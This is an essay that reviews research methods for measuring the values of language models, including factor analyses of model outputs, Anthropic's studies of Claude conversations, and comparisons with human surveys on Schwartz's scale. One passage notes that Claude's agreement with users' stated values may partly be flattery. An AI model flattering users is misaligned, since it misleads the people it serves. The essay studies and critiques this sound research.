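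Of the 200 items, 146 supported their value, so a scorer that always answered "support" would have got 73 per cent of the directions right. The items were also short sentences that psychologists had written to express one value clearly. Chatbot advice is longer and full of qualifications, and the test does not show how accurately ValueLlama scores it.

In a similar check of the parser on human writing, four graduate students trained in psychology examined 88 statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from 20 blog passages. They agreed that about 90 per cent were value-laden and described the author accurately, and that 88 per cent made sense on their own. They judged that the parser had found 94 per cent of what it should have.

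Ye and colleagues also compared their scores for 791 blogs with those from an established dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value. For Schwartz's four higher-order values, the two methods correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. They concede that the correlations are not strong but attribute this to the dictionary method, which can count the word "money" in a story about handing in lost cash as evidence that the writer values power. Word counting does have this flaw, but correlations this close to zero still give the new method almost no independent support.

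### 693 subjects from 33 models

The 33 models include seven from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, five from OpenAI and five from Meta's Llama series. At least 19 are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Ye and colleagues combined each model with 21 prompts, for 33 × 21 = 693 subjects:

- One default prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant.
- Nineteen anchoring prompts covered Schwartz's 19 narrower values, one each. The prompt for achievement reads "Answer questions as an AI assistant that desires being ambitious and successful."
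- One further anchoring prompt concerned the welfare of animals.

Only 33 of the 693 subjects were models in their ordinary state. The anchors come from Rozen and colleagues, but Ye and colleagues replaced "a person" with "an AI assistant".

Ye and colleagues rejected temperature settings as a source of variety and consider anchoring prompts the best available way to cover the whole range of values. They add that companies routinely instruct their chatbots to play a role, so steered models resemble the ones the public uses. They argue that prompts based on Schwartz's values do not bias the result, because making a model favour power does not determine how power relates to self-direction. That is hard to accept without a test, since Rozen and colleagues found that anchoring a model to one value also raises the neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle.

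### Five factors and 92 values

Ye and colleagues used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It replaces the 123 scores with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between subjects as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. On a graph, these amounts fall steeply and then level off, and analysts usually stop near the bend, or "elbow". Here the elbow came at the fifth or sixth component, and Ye and colleagues kept five because those five were reliable.

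They also dropped values that blurred the pattern, which left 92 of the 123. The last column of the table gives the average correlation r between the values in each factor. It follows from alpha and the number of values k if all the values vary about equally:

r = α / (k − α(k − 1)).

| Factor | Values | Highest loadings | Alpha | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity 0.890, empathy 0.885, teamwork 0.872 | 0.957 | 0.34 |
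| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804, adventure 0.798 | 0.919 | 0.32 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism 0.708, order 0.694, responsibility 0.682 | 0.842 | 0.26 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence 0.601, impact 0.527, proactivity 0.460 | 0.761 | 0.35 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649, logic 0.618 | 0.722 | 0.39 |

All five alphas pass the usual minimum of 0.7. Social Responsibility has a much higher alpha than Rationality because it contains 43 values and Rationality contains four. On average, the values within Rationality are slightly more closely related than those within Social Responsibility. Rationality's lower alpha is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the factor, which Ye and colleagues single out as a departure from human values, although four values are few for such a broad dimension.

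The names fit some factors better than others. "Responsibility" is in Rule-Following, not Social Responsibility, and "rule-following" has the second-lowest loading of the terms in Rule-Following (0.445). "Accuracy" and "knowledge" are in Social Responsibility, though one might expect them in Rationality. Social Responsibility also includes democracy, work-life balance, professionalism and hope, and might be better described as general approval of good things.

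### A circle of five points

Ye and colleagues report that the factors form a circle, as Schwartz's values do. These are the correlations:

| | Risk-Taking | Rule-Following | Self-Competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Risk-Taking | | −0.55 | 0.28 | −0.15 |
| Rule-Following | | | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Self-Competence | | | | 0.02 |

Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with Risk-Taking. The opposition between Risk-Taking and Rule-Following is the clearest result, and it resembles Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. It also counts against Biedma and colleagues' view that the dimensions of a model's values do not conflict.

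The evidence for a full circle is weaker. Only one of the ten correlations is strongly negative, and Social Responsibility has no real opposite. When a statistical model can place five points anywhere on a circle, some arrangement will often roughly fit ten correlations. The test of Schwartz's theory was harder because the theory specified the order of its values in advance.

### The same models under hostile questions

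Ye and colleagues then checked whether a model's scores depend on the questions. They scored 17 of the models with the default prompt on the five factors twice, once using questions from the 2024 paper and once using prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The correlation between each model's two sets of five scores averaged 0.87.

Most models had correlations above 0.88, and Llama 2 7B reached 0.985. The first version of Mistral 7B had a correlation of only 0.186, but its successor's was 0.980. The high average is encouraging because requests for advice and attempts to provoke harm have little in common. But a correlation over five numbers can easily be high if every assistant scores well on Social Responsibility and poorly on Risk-Taking. In that case, one model's scores on the first set would also match a different model's scores on the second. Ye and colleagues could have ruled this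 out by comparing the correlations within models with those between models. The test also doesn't show that the same five factors would emerge from the second set of questions, because it assumed those factors from the start.

### A scorer that already knows how values relate

The most serious doubt concerns ValueLlama. In 2024, Ye and colleagues suggested that it gives more coherent results than questionnaires partly because it has learned how different values correlate and uses those correlations when it scores. They count this as an advantage, and it may be one for measuring how much a model favours a known value. But it is a problem for discovering how a model's values are organised, because the factors are derived from the correlations between scores.

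If ValueLlama has learned from human texts that whatever supports adventure opposes stability, it will score every adventurous statement as opposing stability, and the two values will look opposed in any group of models. In the five-factor system, adventure loads at 0.798 on Risk-Taking and stability at −0.701. Some of that opposition is surely real, since a user often can't have both, but the analysis cannot separate it from any opposition that ValueLlama's scoring adds.

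The design makes this worse because each statement can count towards any of the 123 values. One sentence about treating colleagues fairly could raise the scores for equity, equality, respect, justice and teamwork. In Schwartz's questionnaires, each item belongs to a single value, so two values can correlate only if respondents answer different items similarly. Ye and colleagues had written a separate question for every value, so they could have scored each value only on the answers to its own question. Any factors that still appeared would depend much less on the scorer. Having people score a sample would be a further check, especially if each rater judged only one value.

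The study also covers only English. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a model's values can vary with the language of the conversation, and they plan to extend the method to other languages.

All 33 models date from 2023 and 2024, and seven of them are versions of Llama 2. They include none of the later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers have since changed what they train assistants to do and how they train them. If the five factors come largely from assistant training, newer models may not share them.

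## The case from real conversations: service and knowledge values come first

Biedma et al. and Ye et al. both studied answers to prompts that researchers had written. A team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, instead studied conversations that ordinary users had started. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) counted 3,307 different values in Claude's answers, of which helpfulness and professionalism were the most common. In July 2026 Anthropic followed this with a study of newer models in 20 languages. Together the two studies cover more than 600,000 conversations, although in both, Claude itself read the conversations and named the values.

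### Why start from use

*Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the first study for general readers, describes a parent who asks how to look after a new baby. Claude can stress caution and safety, or convenience and practicality, and no fact determines which is right. Huang and colleagues argue that most tests of models' values take their dimensions from human psychology without showing that they matter in assistants' work. They prefer to identify the considerations that shape assistants' answers and build the categories from those.

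They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. The approach draws on revealed preference, the economists' idea that what people want can be inferred from what they choose. Suppose a user complains that their job doesn't suit them. If Claude suggests reshaping the role, it has expressed "personal agency", and if it suggests using the job to learn new skills, it has expressed "professional growth". Nobody has to ask Claude what it values, so the main objection to ValueLex doesn't apply.

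This notion is much looser than Schwartz's because a consideration can count if it affects a single reply. The team makes no claim about what Claude is like inside.

### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

The sample was 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered in 91 per cent of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, rated each conversation on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective. "What's the capital of France?" is on the first level, a request to debug a function on the second, planning a two-week trip to Italy on the third, and "Should I become a vegetarian?" on the fourth. The team kept only the conversations on the upper two levels, which left 308,210, or 44 per cent of the sample.

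Claude 3.5 Sonnet read these conversations and summed up each value it found in one to four words. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant helped users achieve what they valued, raised its own considerations, or redirected a request. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, and the software discarded any label that came from only one or a few of them. Claude found an average of 4.0 values per conversation and none in 1.4 per cent of conversations.

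To show how the prompts work, Huang and colleagues ran them on a few public conversations. In one, a user asked for shorter titles for a shop's plastic chillies and fake cream cakes, and the assistant supplied them. The filter classified this as subjective, and the labeller found four values: helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A second prompt, limited to values the assistant had stated, returned "none". Under the team's definition, doing the task well expresses values, though most people would say the assistant had simply done what the user wanted.

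Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and approved the labels in 98.8 per cent of cases. The reviewers had to think of values themselves and see whether the labels covered those values. The team did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, which matters for such an open judgement.

### Five domains, chosen in advance

The team sorted the 3,307 values into 266 groups, then 26, then five. They used k-means, the same clustering method as Biedma and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted the groups' names and descriptions, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

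| Domain | Share of all mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well: quality, efficiency, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Gaining and checking knowledge: rigour, logic, method |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment of people and information |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, psychological wellbeing |

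The researchers told the algorithm to stop at five domains, so the number isn't a finding about Claude. Because the algorithm grouped the labels by meaning, the domains also don't show which values Claude tends to express together. Each domain's share of mentions is more informative. Practical and epistemic values make up 53.6 per cent of all mentions, and Huang and colleagues point out that few of the human frameworks they examined include epistemic values such as "logical coherence".

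The individual values lean the same way. These are the five commonest for Claude and for its users, as a share of the subjective conversations:

| Rank | Claude | Share | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Helpfulness | 23.4% | Authenticity | 3.8% |
| 2nd | Professionalism | 22.9% | Efficiency | 2.6% |
| 3rd | Transparency | 17.4% | Clarity | 2.2% |
| 4th | Clarity | 16.6% | Professionalism | 1.5% |
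| 5th | Thoroughness | 14.3% | Directness | 1.5% |

Claude's five most common values account for nearly 24 per cent of all its value mentions. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each appear less than 0.04 per cent of the time, including "filial piety" and "architectural clarity".

### Values that Claude states and values it only shows

Huang and colleagues conclude from the second table that Claude concentrates on a few service values while people express more varied ones. But the two halves of the table measure different things. The labeller counted any value that Claude's answers implied, but only those that users stated outright, again for privacy. If someone planning a family reunion says they want to strengthen family bonds, "family bonds" counts, but a concern for cheap accommodation that only shows in their choices does not.

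Counting only stated values makes a large difference. Under that rule, the labeller found no user values in 54.9 per cent of conversations. In another prompt, the team asked how Claude responded to values that the user expressed "or strongly implied", and the share of conversations without any fell to 35.7 per cent.

When the team counted Claude's stated values separately, the order changed, and intellectual honesty (2.6 per cent), harm prevention (0.9) and epistemic humility (0.8) became prominent. Intellectual honesty is then about as common as the leading values among users, so much of the apparent concentration in Claude's values comes from counting those it implies but doesn't state. Service values were bound to drop, though, because for this count the team prompted the labeller to ignore the politeness and professionalism that anyone would expect of an assistant.

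Whether service values come first depends on whether ordinary good service counts as a value. The researchers debated this while checking the labels and decided to count it, because leaving it out would give an incomplete picture of how Claude behaves. That decision is sensible for describing Claude but less suitable for comparing it with people, whose conduct at work would also earn many labels like "professionalism" and "thoroughness."

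### Which values hold steady

Schwartz requires a value to apply across situations, and Huang and colleagues argue that Claude's most common values do. They calculated a coefficient of variation for each value, the standard deviation of its frequency across tasks divided by its average frequency. A lower coefficient means the value appears more consistently across tasks. Transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42) had the lowest coefficients, and all three are among the five most common values.

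Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because rare values have higher coefficients even when counts vary only by chance. A value that averages four mentions per task would then have a coefficient of about 0.5, while one that averages 2,500 would have 0.02. Transparency is steady only compared with the other values, since its coefficient of 1.23 means that its spread between tasks is larger than its average.

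Many other values belong to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" comes up far more than expected when users want advice on relationships, "human agency" when they discuss the ethics of technology, and "historical accuracy" when they ask about controversial events. To find such links, the team compared the observed number of mentions O with the number E that would occur if value and task were unrelated:

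residual = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − value's share of all mentions) × (1 − task's share of all mentions)).

They treated residuals above 4.33 as significant, a high threshold meant to account for 3,307 comparisons. The residual for historical accuracy and controversial events was 24.55. This shows that the link is real, but a residual is a poor guide to a link's strength because it also depends on the amount of data. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 mentions, a value with 1,000 mentions and a task with 2,000 would be expected to coincide 20 times by chance. If they coincided 60 times, the residual would be 9.1. With a tenth of the data and the same threefold excess, it would be 2.9 and no longer significant.

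Huang and colleagues nevertheless use residuals to rank one association above another, which only works if the amounts of data are similar.

### Frequent values and defended values

How often a value appears is also different from how much it matters when values conflict. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent, mostly when users wanted harmful or explicit content. In those cases, "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention" became prominent. Huang told VentureBeat, in *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations*, that Claude seldom expresses intellectual honesty or harm prevention in everyday exchanges but will defend them if pushed. Anthropic suggests that such refusals might reveal the model's deepest values, as hard choices can reveal a person's.

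Schwartz's theory is about priorities, so this rare resistance may be closer to what he means by a value than the thousands of polite, thorough answers are. On that reading, Claude expresses helpfulness most often but puts harm prevention first when the two conflict, so a taxonomy that ranked values by frequency would put them in the wrong order.

Agreement is also hard to interpret because the team can't tell how much of Claude's mirroring is appropriate and how much is flattery. When a user said they valued professionalism, for example, Claude expressed it too in 69.1 per cent of conversations. Some labels may not be about Claude at all. If a user asks for a prayer, the labeller may record "religious devotion", and the researchers concede that it isn't clear Claude holds that value in any sense.

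### Does Claude need a framework of its own?

Huang and colleagues suggest that AI systems "may require distinct value frameworks reflecting their unique roles and capabilities", because Claude's steady values are about service, practicality and knowledge, whereas human frameworks emphasise values such as self-enhancement and conservation. They also write that a model's hedonism score on Schwartz's scale is unlikely to help much in understanding how it behaves.

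The remark about hedonism comes from the paper's review of earlier work, not from the conversations. That earlier work had found that models answer human questionnaires in systematically different ways from people. The paper reports a counterpart in its own taxonomy for every value on Schwartz's list, and it places pleasure among the personal values. The conversations show that such personal values are a small part of what Claude expresses at work.

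The word "roles" in their conclusion deserves more weight than "AI". A librarian or tax adviser would probably also be labelled helpful, professional, clear and thorough, based on a week of their conversations with clients. If so, the distinctive values come from the job, and psychologists already use Schwartz's ten values to describe people who do such jobs. Running the same prompts on transcripts of human advisers would help settle this, but the team did not do so.

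Training is the other likely source of these values. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues find that many of the discovered values fit under those three headings, with "accessibility" under helpful, "historical accuracy" under honest and "child safety" under harmless. They take the match as a sign that training works. An assistant trained by another company with other aims might therefore produce a different list. Claude also did the labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that its training could have biased it towards seeing helpfulness. They reply that Claude may also be better placed to recognise the principles behind its own answers.

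### How the mix of tasks shapes the counts

The team repeated the analysis on separate samples from two other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were similar to 3.5 Sonnet's. For Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model, helpfulness appeared in only 10.5 per cent of conversations, against 24.0 per cent for 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison shows how much the totals depend on what people ask, so the lower figure alone is weak evidence that Opus was less inclined to be helpful.

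But people used Opus for different things, most often writing academic papers, followed by creative writing. In software development alone, helpfulness was nearly twice as prominent for Opus (17.5 per cent) as in the main sample (9.0 per cent), so the order reversed. In creative writing, "authenticity" came first for Opus. The Opus sample had only 9,218 subjective conversations, and the software figures come from a fraction of those.

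The totals also depend on what people use the model for. Practical and epistemic values dominated partly because people in February 2025 were bringing Claude a lot of technical and professional work. If Claude became popular for companionship, the social and personal domains would grow without any change to the model.

### Four axes from 309,815 conversations

A list of 3,307 values is too long to compare models with, although later researchers have used it to test them. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published on 13 July 2026, reduces it to four axes and tries to remove the effect of what users ask. The work had four steps:

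1. The researchers merged values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339.
2. They sampled 309,815 conversations with subjective tasks, split equally between three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 commonest languages on Claude.ai. This gave about 5,000 for each combination of model and language.
3. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. It labelled the user's values in the same way, along with the task and topic.
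4. After adjusting for task, topic and the user's values, they used dimensionality reduction, a relative of factor analysis, to find the axes that best summarise which values Claude expresses together.

| Axis | Strongest values at the first end | Strongest values at the second end | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodation, adaptability | Responsible communication, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
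| Warmth vs. Rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | Intellectual honesty, humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch; Indonesian |

Step 3 avoids a fault in ValueLex, because a labeller working through a fixed list has no reason to skip a synonym. But the labeller could apply all four of the strongest values at the warm end (positive framing, warmth, positivity and encouragement) to one friendly sentence. As with ValueLlama, the labeller's sense of which words belong together may explain part of the pattern.

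The fixed list also cannot include values that only newer models express, because it came from conversations held in early 2025, mostly with one model.

### What the axes leave out

Helpfulness and professionalism, the most common values in 2025, are not among the strongest contributors to any of the four axes. This doesn't contradict the first study. An axis, like a factor, describes only differences, so a common value can be missing from all four. Since the first study identifies which values are common and the second identifies how values vary, a taxonomy built on only one would miss much of what the other found.

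The four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder, in *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, specifies that this is the variation left after the adjustments, and treats the figure as a serious limit on what the method can explain. If all 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, however, any four would account for only about 1.2 per cent (4/339). The axes therefore reflect real structure in the labels, though they leave most of the variation unexplained.

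The Decoder also reports that two of the axes aren't true opposites, since depth could appear in the same conversation as brevity, and candor alongside execution. More deference, however, tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigor. These two tradeoffs are evidence against the claim by Biedma and colleagues that a model's values don't conflict, because Claude seems to express less of one value when it expresses more of the other, even when the task, topic and user's values are held constant.

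More fundamentally, Schwartz's axes describe how people differ from one another, whereas these describe how conversations with three closely related models differ. If an assistant's position on an axis changes from one conversation to the next, that axis may be closer to a person's manner or mood than to their values.

### Differences between models and languages

Each model does have its own average position. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth (0.17 standard deviations from the overall mean), deference (0.14) and brevity (0.14). It often affirmed users' ideas and joked with them. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). It warned of risks unprompted and challenged false assumptions. Opus 4.6 was closer to the middle, leaning slightly towards rigor (0.10), deference (0.09) and brevity (0.08). It tended to get straight to the point.

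Anthropic calls these differences small relative to the variation between conversations. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal curve, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the models were identical. A company could detect that shift across thousands of conversations, but a user could hardly tell from one reply which model wrote it.

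Anthropic finds the profiles credible because they match what users and its own staff say about the models. The Decoder objects that the company is comparing its results with its own descriptions, which is not an independent check. User comments are a slightly better check, but people who have read that a model is warm may be more likely to notice warmth.

Language made the most difference on Warmth vs. Rigor and on Candor vs. Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful, and praised people's work more. In English and Russian, it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The company doesn't know the cause. Training data is scarcer in some languages and may contain more of certain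 kinds of writing, and Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms.

The labeller, Sonnet 4.6, could also be part of the cause. It was one of the three models under study, and it may read politeness in Arabic as warmth where an Arabic speaker would see ordinary good manners. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out some bias. Tran (2026) quotes the company's further warning, in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, that the study does not "imply that Claude intrinsically holds values".

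### One company's conversations

Both studies cover Claude alone, so neither can show that service and knowledge values come first in AI systems generally. Few outsiders could check whether they do. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results.

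The method also needs many real conversations, so a developer can't run it on a model before release. Huang told VentureBeat in 2025 that the team was working on variants that could catch problems earlier.

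## The case for keeping Schwartz's scale, alone or beside another

Anthropic's four axes describe only Claude, so its figures can show that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, but not whether Claude is warmer than people who speak Hindi. Other researchers have kept Schwartz's values because they want to compare models with people. Some use his scale alone, and others use it alongside other theories.

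### Comparing a model with people

Measuring how far a model's values differ from people's requires measuring both on the same scale. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *ValueCompass*, gave five language models and 112 people in seven countries a list of 56 specific values from Schwartz's work, set in scenarios such as healthcare and education. They measured misalignment on each value as the difference between the model's score and the people's. For example, people often endorsed "national security", while the models largely rejected it.

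The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an average "alignment rate" of 0.529, but it may have agreed with people on well over half of the values. The rate is an F1 score, which measures how far two sets overlap, and Shen and colleagues code "disagree" as 1. If they calculate it in the usual way, it covers only the values that people or models reject. Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of those 10. The F1 score is 2 × 8 / (10 + 20) = 0.53, even though they agree on 42 of the 56 values. The overall figures also rest on a small human sample, with four people for each scenario in each country.

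The need for comparison supports using a shared scale, but not necessarily Schwartz's. Researchers could score people on Competence or Rationality too. Some participants might have preferred that, since they dismissed "ambitious", "wealth" and "enjoying life" as irrelevant to AI. Their own priorities included fairness (27 mentions), trustworthiness (19), accuracy (10) and transparency (8). The advantage of Schwartz's scale is that psychologists have already measured its values in large samples from dozens of countries, whereas Biedma et al. and Ye et al. derived their dimensions from models alone. Even a shared scale can mislead if its questions measure different things in people and in models, a problem known as a failure of measurement invariance.

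### Knowing in advance which values conflict

Schwartz's theory also specifies which values should conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes 12 conflicts for models directly from his circle. Four set self-enhancement against self-transcendence, and eight set openness to change against conservation. A plain list of values doesn't show which ones conflict. The 92 values in Ye and colleagues' system form 4,186 pairs, and a researcher would have to guess which pairs conflict or find out from data.

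Schwartz's theory also gives researchers predictions to check. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares ways of steering a model, which means adding a direction to its internal activity so that it expresses a chosen value more strongly. Two families of methods strengthened the chosen value about equally well, but one also shifted the other values in line with the theory, while the other shifted related values unpredictably. Measuring only the chosen value would not have revealed this difference.

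Model-derived taxonomies could yield predictions of this kind. For example, other researchers can now test whether the opposition between Risk-Taking and Rule-Following holds in newer models.

### Whether results add up across studies

A common list of values lets researchers compare new results with old ones. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* cites five studies from 2023 to 2025 that applied Schwartz's values to language models. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) analyses 366,120 forced choices by eight models. It uses Schwartz's scale because the scale covers human motives, defines how values relate to one another and has been validated across cultures.

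In practice, the results have agreed only partly. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, asked 44 models to rate realistic replies to users, and found that most models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Security and self-direction again ranked high, but benevolence was near the bottom. Results for achievement also differed between studies. It was low in *Value Portrait* but not in Ye and colleagues' free-text scores from 2024.

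Shared names make these disagreements easy to see, but they can also hide the reason for them. Psychologists call it a jingle fallacy when scales that measure different things have the same name, as *semanticfa* (2026) explains. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a review of 17 papers that measure social concepts from text, warns that results can appear to accumulate under one label even though the underlying variables are not comparable. "Benevolence" may be such a case when it is scored in a rated reply and in an agent's actions. Results on Schwartz's scale can therefore be combined only where the scoring methods also agree.

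### A fixed scale for changing models

If researchers derived a new taxonomy from each generation of models, they could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the scale. A fixed scale lets them follow a trend. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored models on Schwartz's values and found that the scores became more tightly clustered from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They saw the same pattern in the Qwen and Llama families.

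A list of values derived from models can also stay fixed, as Anthropic's did across three models, and either kind of list will miss new values. Schwartz's scale has the added advantage of a human reference point, which does not change when developers train models differently.

### 106 models and 95,000 people on one scale

Zhang and colleagues also provide the fullest recent comparison between models and people. Their human data come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and has about 95,000 valid respondents. They put 242 of the survey's questions to 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open. They asked each question with 625 backgrounds, which covered every combination of five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model.

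They then converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. For example, when asked how important friends are, a respondent who answers "very important" scores 1.00, and the other three options score 0.66, 0.33 and 0.00. A respondent's score for each value is the average over the questions assigned to it. Each person is then a point in a ten-dimensional space, and each country or model is a cloud of points.

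To measure how far apart two clouds are, Zhang and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance. If we think of each cloud as a heap of sand, the distance reflects the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other, with effort rising with the square of how far each grain moves. They treat each cloud as a normal distribution, which gives an exact formula. For a single value, with means μ and standard deviations σ for the model and the humans, it is

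W² = (μ_model − μ_human)² + (σ_model − σ_human)².

The first term measures how far the averages differ, and the second how far the spreads differ. Suppose a country averages 0.60 on security with a standard deviation of 0.20, while a model averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then W² = 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.085, so W is about 0.29, and the shift in the average accounts for 74 per cent of W². With ten values, the first term becomes the squared distance between two points in ten dimensions. The second uses covariance matrices, which also record how the values vary together:

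W² = ‖μ_m − μ_h‖² + Tr(Σ_m + Σ_h − 2(Σ_m^½ Σ_h Σ_m^½)^½).

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. If that distance came entirely from differences in averages and were spread evenly over the ten values, it would be about 0.15 on each. Most models were farther than 0.484 even from the country they most resembled. About 91.9 per cent of the squared gap between models and people came from the difference in averages. Models also tend to vary less than people do, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national group.

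Researchers could not state these findings in terms of Competence, Character and Integrity, because there is no measurement of the largest gap between countries on those dimensions. A researcher needs to know the range of human societies to say that a model lies outside it.

### Countries are not people

Comparing models with countries makes the models look stranger than they may be. A country's average hides most of the variety among its citizens, so countries lie closer together than individuals do. Zhang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.527 between people, which is more than the largest distance between countries. The two figures are comparable because the Wasserstein distance between two single points is the ordinary distance. Many individuals, like the models, would probably not match any country closely.

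Many models still look unusual compared with groups of people. Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey respondents into five clusters. The most extreme cluster holds about a tenth of respondents, and its centre lies 0.691 from the average of all humans. The 12 closed models in the main results lie an average of 0.984 from the human average, and the ten open ones 0.752. Individual models range from Hunyuan 7B at 0.410 to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.608, is closer to the human average than the centre of the extreme cluster is.

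The finding about uniformity compares variation between people in a country with variation in one model's answers across different imagined situations. One person who answered the same questions 625 times would very likely also vary less than a whole country. The result does show that a single model is a poor stand-in for a population, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret it.

### Language models decided what the survey measures

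Schwartz did not write the 242 survey questions, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models decide which of his values each one measures, and took a majority vote. All five assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which covers concern for people close to oneself, seems to fit better. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimous votes as the most reliable, but this one suggests that five models can make the same odd choice. The study also reports the values of four of these five models.

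Wrong labels would weaken some findings more than others. People and models answered the same questions under the same labels, so wrong labels could not by themselves create a gap between the two groups. They could change its size, since a question assigned to two values counts twice. They matter most for claims about which values models favour. Stimulation was the top value for nine of the 12 closed models, but if the stimulation questions partly measure how much a respondent cares about friends, the value those models favoured needs a different label.

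Other studies give mixed evidence on how far to trust such labels. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 human evaluators accepted 83.5 per cent of the Schwartz labels that a model had given to moral dilemmas. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), Gemini found Schwartz's values in the morals of stories much more often than a second annotator did, although both ranked the differences between human-written and model-written morals in the same order. In a harder test, Han and colleagues asked people how similar labelled texts were to their own thoughts, then checked whether those who agreed with a text held the value on its label. They did for only 5 per cent of the texts sampled from a dataset labelled by people, and 10 per cent of those from a dataset labelled by a model.

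The tests measure different things. An evaluator can accept a label because it looks plausible, even if agreeing with the text has little to do with holding the value. Human labels also did poorly, so replacing the five models with people might not solve the problem.

### Ranking the same statements

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, also compared models with people, but used a ranking instead of ratings. They wrote 140 moral statements, gave each a main label from Schwartz's 19 narrower values, and had 35 people and 12 models sort them by priority. In this method, called a Q-sort, statements go into nine columns from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest). Each column holds a fixed number, from 8 at either end to 28 in the middle, so even a model that approves of everything can put only 8 statements in the top column.

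Zheng and colleagues found three viewpoints in the human rankings: Empathic Protection (shared by 22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). They used these viewpoints to draw a map of the 140 statements, drew another map for each model, and measured how well each model's map matched the human one after rotating one to fit the other. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best result was 0.372, for GPT-5.1. The highest score on a second measure, which compares the distances between statements on the two maps, was 0.176.

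These low scores are hard to interpret because the human map reflects differences between people, while each model's map reflects differences between ten runs of the same model. If the runs differ mostly at random, the model's map will not look human, whatever the model's priorities. Two of the Qwen models have no score because they gave the same ranking every time, which left no variation to map. A model that reproduced a human viewpoint perfectly on every run would also have no score.

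A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues also correlated each model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint, and the median correlation was only 0.143. But when they rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with the old one at 0.099 at a temperature of 0 and 0.302 at 0.7. A model whose priorities depend so much on phrasing can hardly match anyone's closely. Ranking 140 statements in a single answer may also simply be difficult.

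### Realistic replies tied to people's own values

Han and colleagues used people's ratings instead of labels to link replies to values. They collected 104 questions from conversations with chatbots, a Reddit forum and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each, for a total of 520. They recruited 681 people, who rated how similar replies were to their own thoughts and completed the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. About 46 people rated each reply. A reply became an item for security, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's security scores.

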